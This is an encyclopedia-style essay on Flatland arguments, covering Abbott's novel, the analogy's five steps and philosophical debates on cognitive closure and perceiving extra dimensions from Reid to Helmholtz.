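# Flatland Arguments: Could There Be Dimensions or Features of Reality That We Cannot Conceive?

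## Flatland and the argument drawn from it

In epistemology, a Flatland argument is an argument by analogy about the limits of human minds. It starts from imaginary creatures who live in a flat world and have no notion of a third dimension, and it concludes that humans may likewise have no notion of some part of reality. The name comes from Edwin Abbott Abbott's *Flatland*, a short novel of 1884 in which a sphere visits a square who lives in a plane.

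Abbott (1838–1926) was a classicist and Anglican priest who became headmaster of the City of London School at twenty-six. *Abbott, Edwin Abbott* (Farnell and Jann, 2004) describes *Flatland* as a geometry lesson that is also a social satire and a statement of religious principle. The satire on Victorian class and the low standing of women takes up much of the book and has little to do with the limits of minds. Abbott published the novel under the pseudonym "A Square". *The Fourth Dimension and the Theology of Edwin Abbott Abbott* (Banchoff, 2016) reports that the first edition came out in October 1884 and sold out immediately, and that a second came out in December.

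The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz used flat creatures in public lectures on geometry before Abbott wrote *Flatland*. Stewart (2026), in *How 'Flatland' Explains Higher Dimensions Through Mathematical Fiction*, suggests that Abbott heard of these lectures from the physicist John Tyndall, whom he met in 1871. Banchoff points to Charles Howard Hinton as a closer source. Hinton published an article called "The Fourth Dimension" in 1880 and taught science at Uppingham School while Abbott was writing the book. The mathematics master there, Howard Candler, was Abbott's best friend and the "H. C." to whom he dedicated *Flatland*.

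### Dimensions, cross-sections and the hypercube

A dimension is one of the independent directions in a space, and the number of dimensions is how many numbers it takes to fix a position there. One number fixes a place on a line, two fix a place on a page, and three fix a place in a room. *Slicing and Contours*, an online chapter on geometry from Brown University, gives the example of a meeting at the corner of Seventh Avenue and Fourth Street on the fifth floor, or (7, 4, 5). To keep the appointment one also needs a fourth number, the hour. In that sense time is a fourth dimension, and relativity theory treats it as one. Abbott, writing twenty years before relativity, meant instead a fourth direction in space, at right angles to length, breadth and height and of the same kind as they are.

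A cross-section is the part of a higher-dimensional object that lies within a lower-dimensional space. If someone pushes a ball down through the surface of a pond, its cross-section at the surface begins as a point, becomes a circle that widens and then narrows, and ends as a point. A creature that lived on the surface and knew nothing of air or depth would meet these circles one after another and naturally take them for a single round animal that was born, grew, shrank with age and died. A cube that went through face first would be, in Brown University's phrase, "a square for a while". The same cube sent through corner first would appear as a small triangle that grew, became a hexagon, then a triangle again, and shrank to nothing. The creature would have no obvious reason to connect these shapes with the earlier square.

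The same holds one dimension up. A four-dimensional ball passing through our space would look like a point that swelled into an ordinary ball, shrank and vanished. From this alone, we could not distinguish it from a balloon being inflated and then deflated.

A hypercube is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. A square that moves straight up by the length of its side traces out a cube, and a cube that moved by the length of its side in a fourth direction would trace out a hypercube. A hypercube has sixteen corners, and eight cubes bound it, as six squares bound a cube. If it passed through our space cube-first, we would see "a cube for a while". Eight of its corners would appear at the first instant and the other eight at the last. Mathematicians can describe a hypercube whether or not anything physical corresponds to it.

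### The story

Abbott asks the reader to put a penny on a table and lower an eye to the table's edge. The circle narrows to an oval and finally to a straight line. Flatlanders see everything from that position, so a triangle, a square and a circle all look like lines to them. They tell one another apart by voice, by feeling a corner, or, if they have had an expensive education, by how the lines dim in fog. The sides of a triangle recede into the fog more steeply than those of a pentagon, so a triangle's line dims faster toward its ends. From such cues Flatlanders work out very accurately the angles that they never see.

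The narrator, a Square with a taste for geometry, dreams of Lineland, a world of one dimension. Its King is a line about six and a half inches long, who sees only points and takes his line for the whole of space. Each man in Lineland has a voice at either end, and the King's wives, thousands of miles away, have calculated his length from the interval between the two sounds. The Square tells the King that besides northward and southward there is a motion from left to right, and the King asks him to show it or describe it. When the Square suggests moving toward where one's side is facing, the King asks how a man can move "in the direction of his inside". The Square then moves out of the line, and the King, who sees a point disappear, announces that the stranger is dead. From outside, the Square describes the order and spacing of the King's retinue, but the King replies that any child in his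 capital knows that.

The next evening, the Square himself is told of an extra dimension. He has just sent his grandson, a clever young Hexagon, to bed for asking what the third power of a number could mean in geometry, when a circle appears in the closed room and keeps changing size. The visitor is a sphere, and the Square sees its cross-section. The Sphere explains that space extends in a third direction, "up above and down below". The Square asks him to point in that direction, or to measure the "height" that the Sphere says every Flatlander has, and the Sphere can do neither. So he rises through the plane, and his circle shrinks to a point, vanishes and comes back. Any child in Spaceland, our three-dimensional world, could have predicted this, but the Square concludes that a circle has done it, probably by a conjuring trick.

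The Sphere turns to analogy. A moving point makes a line and a moving line makes a square, so a square moving upward must make another figure, whose corners and sides one can count in advance. The Square gives the right answer at each stage, then loses his temper and attacks the Sphere. The Sphere then tries demonstrations. He lifts an account tablet out of a locked cupboard without opening it and touches the Square in the stomach, but the Square decides he is dealing with a dangerous magician and tries to pin him to the wall until help comes. Finally, the Sphere pulls him out of the plane.

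Now the Square looks down and sees his house with all its rooms open, his sons asleep, and the contents of his cabinet. But when the Sphere stacks square cards into a cube, he sees only an ugly, irregular flat figure. He has to handle it and take lessons in light, shade and perspective before it looks solid to him.

Once the Square understands the third dimension, he asks to see the Sphere's insides. He reasons that if a being from the third dimension can look into a closed house in Flatland, a being from a fourth could look into a closed solid, and he asks to be taken there. The Sphere answers, "There is no such land. The very idea of it is utterly inconceivable." The Square replies by extending the Sphere's own analogy to a body with sixteen corners and eight bounding cubes, the hypercube. He also asks whether people in Spaceland have ever reported visitors who entered closed rooms and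 vanished again. The Sphere admits that they have, but says most people attribute the reports to disturbances in the brain. The Square is speculating about a sixth and a seventh dimension when he finds himself falling back into Flatland.

In another dream the Sphere shows him Pointland, whose one inhabitant is a point. It is its own universe and has no idea even of the number two. When the Square shouts abuse at it, the point takes the words for its own thoughts and congratulates itself on them. On the way home the Sphere admits that he was wrong to be angry about higher dimensions, and he teaches the Square how to construct solids beyond the cube.

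The Square then tries to convert Flatland. His formula, "Upward, not Northward", only rules out north, a direction within the plane, and so doesn't explain to a Flatlander what upward is. He tries to show his grandson by moving a square, but can only shake it helplessly, and the boy laughs and runs off. The boy has also just heard a herald proclaim that anyone who spreads such teachings faces arrest or worse. The Square writes a treatise but cannot draw what he means, because every diagram in Flatland is a line. About eleven months after his journey he shuts his eye and tries to picture a cube, but fails. He manages it later but never feels sure that he has it right. At last he blurts out the whole story at a meeting of a learned society, and the police take him before the Council. The President asks whether he can indicate the direction he means, and whether he can explain what a cube is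 other than by counting its supposed sides and angles. He can do neither, and the President sentences him to life in prison. Seven years later he has no converts, not even his brother, who was in the Council chamber when the Sphere appeared there.

### The argument in five steps

In the preface to the second edition, Abbott applied the story to his readers. The Square asks them to imagine a visitor from the fourth dimension who says that they see that dimension whenever they open their eyes, without recognizing it. The visitor can neither point along it nor tell them how to measure it. Would they not, the Square asks, have him locked up? The argument behind this question has five steps.

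1. There could be beings whose faculties show them only part of what exists.
2. These beings could form no idea of the rest.
3. Nothing in their experience would tell them that anything was missing.
4. We are like them in the relevant respects.
5. So there may be dimensions or features of reality that we cannot conceive (the weak conclusion), or there probably are (the strong conclusion).

The novel gives a reason to distinguish Steps 1 and 2, which are easy to confuse. Flatlanders cannot see angles, yet they understand what an angle is and can measure one to within half a degree. So being unable to perceive something does not by itself make a being unable to think about it. Step 2 adds the claim that some things cannot be thought about even indirectly. Abbott's clearest example is the King of Lineland, for whom every word the Square offers either refers to something along the line or means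 nothing.

Abbott had to answer an objection to step 3 from his early readers. They pointed out that a line with no thickness would be invisible, so a Flatlander who sees a line must be seeing something slightly high as well as long, and ought to notice the height. The Square agrees that lines have height but denies that anyone would notice it, because all lines in Flatland are equally and infinitesimally high. A dimension implies that things can differ along it, and where nothing varies, nothing draws attention to it. Even a very fine measuring instrument would be useless, because nobody would know what to measure or in which direction. If the Square says that a line has another dimension, his friends suppose that he means its brightness.

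The Flatlanders' experience does include the Sphere, and the Council's secret archives record similar visits at the start of the two previous millennia. *Space*, an essay on what the novel implies for scientific knowledge, considers this kind of evidence through a story in which the Flatlanders are really three-dimensional tiles who perceive only the outline of their top surface. A prankster from our space picks up a Flatlander called Fred, carries him over a guarded wall and puts him down on the other side. Fred reports that he went "over" the wall but cannot explain the word. Investigators find no gap in the wall and settle on delusion or fraud, because the event contradicts laws of nature for which they have excellent evidence. Their conclusion is wrong, although they reason as well as their situation allows. The essay also contains the boldest version of step 2. Flatland physicists might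 build a successful theory with a third coordinate, but on this view they would still not know what the third dimension is, since only a being that lives in it and perceives it could know that.

Abbott supports step 4 through the order of his scenes. First the King and then the Square takes his own world for the whole of space and treats the news of something larger as nonsense. Then the Sphere, who lives in three dimensions as we do, does the same. He has a low opinion of the narrow-minded people beneath him, but he dismisses the fourth dimension in much the same tone the King used about the second. A reader who has laughed at the King and the Square will find it hard to side with him. *Space* takes the step more literally, suggesting that we may ourselves be four-dimensional beings who perceive only three of our dimensions, as the tiles perceive only two of theirs.

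Abbott's preface supports both conclusions in step 5. Speaking through the Square, he asserts that Spaceland has a fourth dimension, for which he suggests the name "extra-height". This goes further than the strong conclusion, though only about space. But the preface ends with the weak conclusion, praising readers of modest mind who, on matters beyond experience, refuse to say either that a thing can never be or that they know just how it must be. Step 5 is also broader than Abbott's story, which concerns directions in space. Anyone who draws a conclusion about features of reality in general is treating space as one example of something broader.

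The story puts some strain on step 2. Argument alone fails to convince the Square, as do the vanishing circle and the burgled cupboard. But once he has seen space, he quickly reasons his way to a fourth dimension and on to an eighth, while the Sphere, who has lived in space all his life, calls the idea inconceivable. The Square's grandson never visits space, yet before the Sphere appears he has worked out that a square which moved "somehow parallel to itself" must make something, though he sees neither how nor what. After his return, the Square can barely picture a cube and says that he holds to the third dimension only by faith, but he could still have told the President that a cube has six sides and eight corners, an answer the President had ruled out in advance.

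## Different ways of failing to grasp something

After the Square returns to Flatland, he can hardly picture a cube, but he can count its corners. Whether he grasps the third dimension depends on which ability "grasp" refers to. The claim that we cannot grasp some part of reality is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that we cannot sense the thing, imagine it, or form any thought about it. It could also mean that we cannot find the true theory of it, that the true theory would never make sense to us, or merely that we lack the evidence. A person can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others, and the Flatland argument depends on which failure is meant.

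### Perceiving, picturing and conceiving

To perceive something is to sense it, and to picture it is to form a sensory image of it. To conceive of it is to have any concept for thinking about it, including a mathematical one. Nobody perceives ultraviolet light, radio waves or carbon dioxide molecules with the senses alone. But *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) points out that scientists have built instruments that turn such things into something we can see or hear, and that they have good theories of all of them.

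People can conceive of some things that they cannot picture. Mathematicians can work out how many corners, edges and faces a hypercube has, what its symmetries are and what its projection into three dimensions looks like, but Boudry and colleagues doubt that mathematicians can picture one as anyone can picture a cube. Similarly, physicists cannot picture four-dimensional space-time curving around a star as easily as they picture an apple falling from a tree, but satellite navigation in phones relies on their equations for it.

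The eighteenth-century empiricist David Hume held that every idea is a copy of some sense impression. On this theory, we cannot conceive of anything we cannot perceive. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind that really worked this way a Humean mind. It could not perceive atoms, so it could form no concept of their properties and could not understand any theory that used atoms to explain visible things. McGinn suggests that dogs and monkeys may have Humean minds, and the King of Lineland behaves as if he had one. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about human beings, and atomic physics is good evidence that he was. So for minds like ours, the limits of the senses are not enough to support step 2 of the Flatland argument, that the beings can form no idea of what they are missing.

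### Closure, boundedness and mysteries

McGinn calls it "cognitive closure" when something lies beyond a mind altogether. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a grasp of that property or an understanding of that theory. Closure is relative to a type of mind, so something closed to rats may be open to monkeys, and something closed to monkeys may be open to us. It has no bearing on whether a property is real. For example, the invisible parts of the spectrum would exist even if no creature could form an idea of them. McGinn uses the notion to argue that we can never explain how the brain produces consciousness.

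A mind that is closed to something may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn expects that a reasonably intelligent Humean mind would find the physical world permanently baffling, and he compares it to a child who can appreciate a problem but cannot formulate the solution. The Flatland argument also assumes that nothing in the beings' experience indicates that anything is missing (step 3), and closure alone does not establish this.

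In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor defined "epistemic boundedness" as the idea that our built-in constitution limits the kinds of problems we can solve, and hence the kinds of things we can know. This is a little wider than McGinn's closure, because it includes a mind that has the concepts to entertain the right answer to a question but cannot tell that the answer is right. Fodor thought that any finite mind, however it came about, must be bounded, because it must have some structure that restricts what it can represent.

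The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which fall within our cognitive capacities, from mysteries, which do not. Collins (2021), in *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction*, notes that Chomsky's remarks on this are scattered over many texts. One of the clearer statements is his lecture *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), where he stresses that a mystery is always a mystery for some organism. No amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze based on prime numbers, because it lacks the concept. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that humans can match only sometimes, and only with sophisticated instruments. Chomsky regards it as a truism that there are mysteries for humans too. The genetic endowment that lets us grow arms and legs also keeps us from growing wings, and he sees no reason why mental capacities should be different. Even if we could keep producing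 new theories forever, some could still be beyond us, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek.

The rat in the maze fails to conceive something, but Chomsky's main historical example is a different kind of failure. In Newton's theory of gravity, bodies attract each other across empty space, with nothing passing between them. Newton himself called the idea "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could fall into it, and John Locke found it inconceivable. Chomsky concludes that scientists after Newton quietly gave up hope of a world they could conceive and settled for theories they could understand. But Newton plainly had a concept of gravitational attraction, since he calculated with it. He could not see how it was possible, which is a much milder failure than the rat's.

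### Missing evidence and missing concepts

To know a fact, we must represent it in thought and have good enough reason to believe that the representation is correct. Thomas Hofweber (2016), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, uses this to distinguish two kinds of ignorance that we could never overcome. We have epistemic ignorance of whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, because we understand the question and it has a right answer, but too little evidence survives to settle it. We are deeply ignorant of a fact if we cannot, even in principle, represent it in thought or language. Deep ignorance would be worse, because we could not even ask whether it was a fact.

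This is compatible with McGinn's view that a closed mind can recognize a problem. A child with no concept of wavelength can ask why the sky is blue, but cannot ask whether air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, the fact that explains the color. Someone can therefore be deeply ignorant of an answer while understanding the question well enough to be bothered by it.

Hofweber calls facts of which we are deeply ignorant ineffable facts, and philosophers dispute whether there are any. Richardson (2026), for example, argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* that human languages can represent any entity that a language could represent at all. In a longer paper, *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2016), Hofweber sets aside several cases that only sound ineffable. When people say that words cannot express how glad they are, words such as "extremely glad" do state the fact, though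 they do not make the hearer feel it. Hofweber does not count picturing a fact as expressing it, because a camera can photograph something for which nobody has a concept.

Hofweber's most useful example is the distances between all the grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10²⁴ grains, so no one could live long enough to state the distance between every pair. But anyone could state the distance between any two of them, so the whole fact is just a very long list of simple facts. He calls it de facto ineffable. A completely ineffable fact would be one that we could not think or say even with unlimited time and memory. He also distinguishes the ineffable from the incomprehensible. Perhaps nobody can understand why there is anything at all, but it is easy to say that there is something.

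When a whole field is stuck, a lack of evidence can be mistaken for a limit of the human mind. Chomsky holds that the basic concepts expressed by human words have no counterpart in the signals of other animals. If so, researchers may never find the evidence that would show how these concepts evolved. Jacob, reviewing Chomsky's *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, points out that this lack of evidence would not show that the question is too hard for human minds.

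### Three conditions and two kinds of closure

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, find three conditions implicit in McGinn's notion of closure. One is that the source of closure must be cognitive, lying in the mind that is trying to know. This excludes our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, since an extraterrestrial in our place could not do so either, however clever it was. If some natural processes are truly random, it also excludes our inability to predict them with certainty, since even a perfect mind could not.

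Closure must also hold in principle, so failing to learn something only because we run out of time, money or interest does not count. And it must be complete, meaning that we cannot come up with any true theory of the thing. Boudry and colleagues think science is more likely to slow down, as each advance takes more resources than the last, than to reach a point where it can go no further. Such a slowdown would limit our knowledge without being closure.

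"In principle" leaves open whose abilities count. No scientist could model the Earth's climate unaided, but scientists with computers do it routinely. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, but the huge team of physicists who detected the particle understand it between them. If we count only what individuals can grasp unaided, we are closed to much of modern science, and closure is too common to be interesting. For its conclusion to be interesting, a Flatland argument must be about humans who have instruments, mathematics and each other's help. Hofweber similarly allows us unlimited time and memory.

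The distinction for which Vlerick and Boudry are arguing concerns the third condition. Representational closure is being unable in principle to produce the true theory of something. Psychological closure is being unable in principle to feel that one understands a true theory, even when one has it. The word "understand" hides the difference. Nobody understands the Sun's apparent motion by means of Ptolemy's astronomy, because that astronomy puts the Earth at the center and is false. But a historian can understand Ptolemy's theory perfectly well. The historian has connected a mind with a theory, and it is a separate question whether the theory connects with the world. Vlerick and Boudry describe four predicaments that we might be in with respect to some property:

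- We can reach the true theory of it, and the theory makes sense to us.
- We cannot reach the true theory, and it would make no sense to us even if someone presented it to us.
- We cannot reach the true theory, but we have a false one that makes sense to us.
- We can reach the true theory, but it never makes sense to us.

They accuse McGinn of overlooking the possibility that we have a true theory that never makes sense to us. McGinn concludes that the correct theory of mind and brain is out of reach because our heads spin when we think about how the two are related, but the spinning could show only psychological closure. Hofweber also finds it unclear whether McGinn means a limit on what we can represent or on what we can understand. McGinn's definition of closure makes the two easy to confuse, because it lists grasping a property alongside understanding a theory as though they were the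 same.

Vlerick and Boudry use Ptolemy's astronomy and Aristotle's physics as examples of a false theory that makes sense. By their own second condition, neither is a case of closure, because later scientists found better theories. The examples do show that a sense of understanding is poor evidence of truth. Vlerick and Boudry's list of predicaments also leaves out a possibility that matters for Flatland, namely a true theory that we could never have produced ourselves but could understand if a visitor taught it to us. They define representational closure as being unable to produce the true theory, but they also speak of properties that humans cannot represent. A theory learned from a visitor would be closed to us on the first wording and open on the second. The Flatland argument should use the second wording, since we can conceive of anything a visitor could teach us.

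### Seven cases

The following cases all come from these writers. Each is a real limit on somebody, but only one involves a failure to conceive.

| Case | What is missing | What is available | Failure to conceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the number of *T. rex* that ever lived was odd | Evidence, most of it long gone | A clear question with two possible answers | No |
| Events beyond the observable universe | Any signal from them | Concepts for describing what might happen there | No |
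| Everyone's telephone number | Time and memory to hold them all | Any one of the numbers | No |
| Electrons, for a dog | The concept of an electron, presumably | Perception of some effects, such as the light of a lamp | Yes |
| Ultraviolet light, for us | The sensation of it | Instruments and a well-tested theory | No |
| A hypercube | A mental image like that of a cube | Its exact geometry | No |
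| Quantum superposition | A sense of understanding how it can be so | Equations that predict experiments very accurately | No |

The dog is the only creature in the table that cannot conceive the thing in question, and we can describe this limitation only because we have the concept it lacks. Nobody can give a parallel example for humans, because stating the fact would require representing it. The lack of examples is therefore no evidence against facts that humans cannot conceive, but it does mean that the case for them has to be indirect.

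Whether we are perceptually closed to something can depend on whether we count instruments as part of our perception. Boudry and colleagues observe that we are closed to ultraviolet light if only the naked eye counts, but open to it if detectors count too. We can conceive of ultraviolet light either way, since a person who had never used a detector could still learn what it is from a physics textbook.

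We cannot picture a hypercube or quantum superposition, and Boudry and colleagues treat both as cases of "imaginative closure", a term they now prefer to "psychological closure". But the two cases differ. A mathematician who cannot picture a hypercube can still understand it, because it has sixteen corners for the same reason that a cube has eight, and every step of the reasoning is clear. Superposition, loosely the idea that a particle can be in two places at once, puzzles even the physicists who calculate with it. Vlerick and Boudry cite a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman that anyone who thinks they understand quantum mechanics does not understand it.

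It is also not obvious that superposition must remain baffling forever, as psychological closure would require. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley's observation that the ideas that the Earth moves, that microscopic organisms can kill people, and that solid objects are mostly empty space were once just as contrary to common sense. People have become used to all three ideas.

### What the Flatlanders lack

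Step 2 of the Flatland argument requires a failure to conceive, because it concerns beings who can form no idea of the rest of reality. Abbott's Square meets none of Vlerick and Boudry's conditions. His ignorance comes mostly from where he lives, since the eye he already has works well enough in space. A journey and a little teaching overcome it, so it does not hold in principle. It is also incomplete, because even before he leaves the plane he can work out how many corners a cube has.

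The King of Lineland is a better candidate for someone who cannot conceive of a further dimension, but nobody ever lifts him out of his line, so the story leaves open whether the limit is in his mind or his situation. The clearest case in the book is the point in Pointland, which has no idea even of the number two.

*Space* claims that Flatland physicists with a successful theory of a third coordinate would still not know what the third dimension is. There may be some truth in this, as there is in the thought that a person blind from birth who knows all about light is missing something about color. But these physicists would have a concept of the third dimension and true beliefs about it. They would be in the position we are in with ultraviolet light, or at worst with superposition, rather than the one a dog is in with electrons.

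One could instead imagine Flatlanders less able than Abbott's, who could not follow even an argument by analogy. Step 2 would then be true of them by stipulation, but step 4, that we are like them in the relevant respects, would be harder to defend. We already have the geometry of four or more dimensions, so we can certainly conceive of a fourth direction in space, even though we cannot perceive it and perhaps cannot picture it. If there is something we cannot conceive at all, a direction in space is a poor model for it, and the dog's situation is a better model for ours than the Square's.

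## Whether limited senses limit the idea of space

Step 2 is the claim that beings who sense only part of reality can form no idea of the rest. Abbott's Square is a poor test of this claim because he can count the corners of a cube before he has seen one. A fairer test needs a being who reasons as well as we do but never senses a third dimension. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid imagined such beings in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* in 1764, 120 years before *Flatland*. He thought they could never arrive at the idea of depth, but the American psychologist William James thought they would.

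### Reid's beings with sight alone

Reid wanted to separate what we get from sight alone from what we learn through touch and experience. A painter can reproduce the appearance of a book on a table exactly on a flat canvas, so Reid concluded that the appearance has only two dimensions, even though the book seems to have length, breadth and thickness. We rarely notice appearances because we treat them as signs and go straight to the things they stand for, as we do with the sounds of a familiar language. When a man walks from ten yards away to a hundred, his visible height shrinks to a tenth, but we don't think he has become shorter.

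Reid then supposed a being that has only the sense of sight, can reflect and reason, and does not treat appearances as signs of anything. In the text reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he writes that a third dimension would be as far beyond this being's ideas as a fourth is beyond ours. It could not even think of one object as behind another. Reid called such beings Idomenians and described their world through an invented traveler, a Rosicrucian named Johannes Rudolphus Anepigraphus. According to *Idomenian Vision*, their eyes detect the direction of incoming light rays but not how far the rays have come.

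The geometry of the Idomenians follows from this one limitation. Suppose an eye sits at the center of a large sphere. Since the eye registers only direction, each point it can see corresponds to one point on the sphere. If the eye looks at a straight ruler, the eye and the ruler's edge lie in a single plane, which cuts the sphere in a great circle, the largest kind of circle on a sphere, like the equator on a globe. So every line that looks straight coincides with part of a great circle, and if it continues far enough it returns to its starting point. The horizon at sea, for example, looks straight wherever one faces but forms a closed circle. Any two great circles cross at two opposite points, so two straight lines in visible space always meet twice if they are long enough.

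The point due north on the horizon, the point due east on the horizon and the point straight overhead form a triangle in visible space. Its sides look straight and each pair meets at a right angle, so its angles add up to 270 degrees rather than the 180 of a triangle on flat paper. The excess over 180 equals 720 degrees multiplied by the fraction of visible space that the triangle covers, which here is an eighth. Two triangles with the same angles must therefore be the same size, so Idomenians cannot make scale drawings. Visible space is also finite, and they express every length and area as a fraction of the whole.

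We do not notice any of this because we see clearly only a small part of visible space at a time. The angles of a triangle with sides of one degree, about twice the width of the full Moon, add up to less than a hundredth of a degree more than 180 degrees.

Reid's geometry is non-Euclidean, meaning that it breaks some of Euclid's rules for flat surfaces and ordinary space. Daniels (1972), in *Thomas Reid's Discovery of a Non-Euclidean Geometry*, argues that Reid found it independently of the mathematicians then working on parallel lines. *Thomas Reid and non-euclidean geometry* dates his discovery sixty years before theirs. That is generous in one way, because astronomers had long known the geometry of the sphere. But they used it to describe a round object in ordinary space, while Reid treated it as the geometry of a space in its own right, which its inhabitants might think was the only one.

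The missing dimension also affects ideas that the Idomenians seem to share with us. When we think of a straight line, we rule out bending to the left or right and bending toward us or away. Reid points out that one can rule out only what one can conceive, so an Idomenian rules out only bending to the left or right. A line that he calls straight can therefore curve around and meet itself. He also cannot think of a surface as either flat or curved, since both ideas involve the third dimension.

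### The overcoming quality

The Idomenians live among solid bodies that move about, so depth constantly affects what they see. When one body passes in front of another, an Idomenian sees the two move into the same place, where one disappears until they separate again, unchanged. Every Idomenian is therefore certain, on the evidence of his senses, that two bodies can occupy the same place at once. He says that the body that stays visible overcomes the other. The traveler finds no human word for this property and calls it the "overcoming quality" of bodies. Idomenian philosophers have written many volumes of theories about it, and have as many theories about why moving bodies keep changing their size and shape.

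Philosophers keep proposing such theories and refuting one another's until a group of wits gives up on science, and then on arithmetic and common sense too. Eventually a reformer proposes looking for the rules by which things happen without asking for causes. He finds mathematical laws that connect the motions, sizes, shapes and overcoming quality of bodies, and constant experience confirms them. He believes the real causes are beyond Idomenian faculties. His position resembles the one Chomsky attributes to physicists after Newton, who calculated with gravity and gave up trying to understand how it was possible.

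So step 3 of the Flatland argument, that nothing in the beings' experience would show that anything was missing, is false of the Idomenians. They know that overcoming needs an explanation, but they do not have one. Reid's conclusion about them depends entirely on step 2.

### James's reply

James replied to Reid in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that an Idomenian, Reid's imagined being with sight but no touch, would arrive at exactly our idea of the external world if he were as intelligent as we are. Even if his eyes could not move, he would only take longer to form it.

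One of James's examples is a stick that pivots about its near end. The observer first sees it side on, at full length. As the far end swings around, the visible length shrinks until the near end hides the far one, then grows back to its original length as the far end comes out on the other side. The observer could regard this as one thing that keeps changing its length. But minds unify their data where they can, James says, so he will presumably come to regard it as a moving stick of constant length. When the near end hides the far end, the depth between them must then equal the length he saw side on, which gives him a measure of depth in units of breadth. Similarly, a colonel who walks toward the middle of his regiment's line sees less and less of its breadth, and when he reaches it he judges the end men to be half a regiment away.

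This would refute Reid if the Idomenian had only a shrinking line to go on, but James also gives him a crude feeling of depth that comes with sight itself. The stick teaches the Idomenian only how much depth corresponds to a given amount of that feeling. Reid agreed with the philosopher George Berkeley that sight alone gives no knowledge of depth. Berkeley's reason was that points at different distances along one line of sight make the same mark on the retina. According to *James on the Perception of Space*, James was a nativist, who thought space is innately given in sensory perception. So he and Reid agree that our knowledge of depth has to start with some sense, but they disagree about whether it can start with sight.

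Neither James nor Reid had good evidence about whether sight alone gives us the idea of depth. James relied on introspection, saying that anyone who lies on a hill and lets the blue sky fill their view feels its depth as well as its breadth, and that a distant landscape looks deeper when one's head is upside down. But people who report such feelings have walked about and handled things all their lives, so their reports cannot show what sight alone would provide. Reid relied on a young patient who gained his sight through an operation by the surgeon William Cheselden and at first thought that everything he saw touched his eye. James attributed such patients' difficulties partly to confusion and partly to the bad state of an eye that has just lost its lens.

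### Shadows and plane beings

Reid mentioned a fourth dimension only to say that we can have no notion of it. The German philosopher and physicist Gustav Fechner argued for one in *Vier Paradoxa* ("Four Paradoxes"), which he published in 1846 as "Dr. Mises", the pseudonym he used for his non-academic writing. According to Frederick Beiser's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dr. Mises' Merry Pranks*, the book opens with a living shadow that regards the human body as *its* shadow, with as much right as we have to say the reverse. Fechner then argues that our inability to conceive a fourth dimension does not rule one out, since creatures in two dimensions could not conceive a third. He thus reached the weak conclusion of the Flatland argument 38 years before Abbott's *Flatland*.

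Fechner also offered a flawed proof that the fourth dimension exists. He pictured the world as a giant ball with smaller balls moving about inside it, and argued that the giant ball itself moves in the fourth dimension. The proof fails because a ball full of other balls can move through ordinary space, or stay where it is. Fechner may well have known this. According to *Gustav Theodor Fechner* (2011), Fechner was also making fun of the methods by which some philosophers proved whatever they pleased.

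Charles Howard Hinton, who published an article on the fourth dimension in 1880, believed that people could learn to picture it and designed sets of colored cubes to teach them. His later book *The Fourth Dimension* argues that a plane being's idea of a square object is an abstraction, a geometrical square. Our idea of a solid is an abstraction too, according to the book, because it leaves out the slight four-dimensional thickness that a thing needs in order to be real. Abbott gave his Flatlanders a similar thickness by making their lines infinitesimally high.

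### What Helmholtz thought we can picture

When Fechner says that we cannot conceive a fourth dimension, he could mean that we cannot picture it or that we cannot think about it at all. Helmholtz was more careful. He described his own flat creatures in his *Review of On the Hypotheses Upon Which Geometry is Based* (1870), and more fully in *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876). He wanted to know whether the axioms of geometry come from logic, the way our minds are built, or experience.

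Helmholtz's creatures are two-dimensional reasoning beings that live on the surface of a solid body and perceive nothing outside it. On an infinite plane, they would work out the geometry taught in schools. On a sphere, they would arrive at the same geometry as the Idomenians, who live in ordinary space but see it as if it were spherical. On an egg, a triangle at the pointed end would have different angles from a triangle with the same sides at the blunt end, so no triangle could slide from one end to the other without changing shape. All these beings have the same powers of logic but different axioms, so Helmholtz inferred that axioms depend on the kind of space one lives in.

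Helmholtz says that none of the creatures living on a surface could "represent" what a surface would generate if it moved out of itself, just as we cannot represent what a solid would generate if it moved out of our space. By this he means imagining "the whole series of sensible impressions" that one would have in such a case. He compares the creatures to a person born blind, who cannot represent colors but can follow a general description of them. So he denies that they can picture a third dimension but leaves open whether they can conceive of one. He could hardly have denied that we have the concept of a fourth, because he was explaining the work of the mathematician Bernhard Riemann, who in 1854 had treated spaces of any number of dimensions purely by calculation.

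Helmholtz thought that we can picture a curved space of three dimensions. The curvature of a space is a quantity that mathematicians can calculate from measurements made inside it. If it is zero everywhere, Euclid's axioms hold. If it is positive, the space is a three-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a sphere. If it is negative, many straight lines pass through any point outside a given straight line without ever meeting that line. Helmholtz called a space of constant negative curvature pseudospherical.

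Helmholtz worked out what a visitor from our space would see in a pseudospherical world and in a spherical one. In a pseudospherical world, the most distant objects would seem to be a limited distance away, say a hundred feet. As the visitor walked toward them, they would expand, more in depth than in height and breadth, while the things behind him shrank. Two lines that looked parallel would spread apart as he followed them. Helmholtz thought the visitor would get used to all this, as people get used to new spectacles within a few hours. In a spherical world, the visitor would see the back of his own head behind everything else, because lines of sight that met no obstacle would travel all the way around and come back to him.

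Helmholtz says a fourth dimension is different because it would be "perfectly new" rather than a modification of anything we already have, and our bodily organization prevents us from picturing it. This also explains why we can easily imagine the experience of a flat being like those in Abbott's story, by thinking away some of our own, while a flat being has nothing from which to build ours.

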